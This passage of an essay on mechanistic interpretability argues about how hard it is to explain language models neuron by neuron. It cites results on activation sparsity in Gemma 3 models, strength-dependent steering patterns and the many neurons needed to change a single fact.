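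However, telling a relevant passage from random text is a fairly easy test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for predictions about unfamiliar material, such as gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to break its rules. This is the right demand, because people most need explanations in unusual situations. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt.

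Another objection concerns the number of neurons a reader would have to follow. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the model they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That suggests a reader could ignore most of the network at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because larger models have many more neurons. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one main job, a claim inneratom-ai has not yet tested.

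The effect of a signal can also depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single pattern of added signals that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt constructed this pattern deliberately, and it isn't a neuron, so it doesn't refute the findings about neurons. But it shows that a description like "this pattern stands for that concept" can be accurate at one strength and wrong at another.

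Even if every neuron had only one job, a list of those jobs would resemble the exam answers that described code line by line without saying what the lines did together. The neurons in the addition network are understandable because people know how sines and cosines combine into a sum. For the largest Gemma 3 model, a complete list would have about 286,000 entries for every token, and a reader would still have to work out why those entries together produce the next word. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact.
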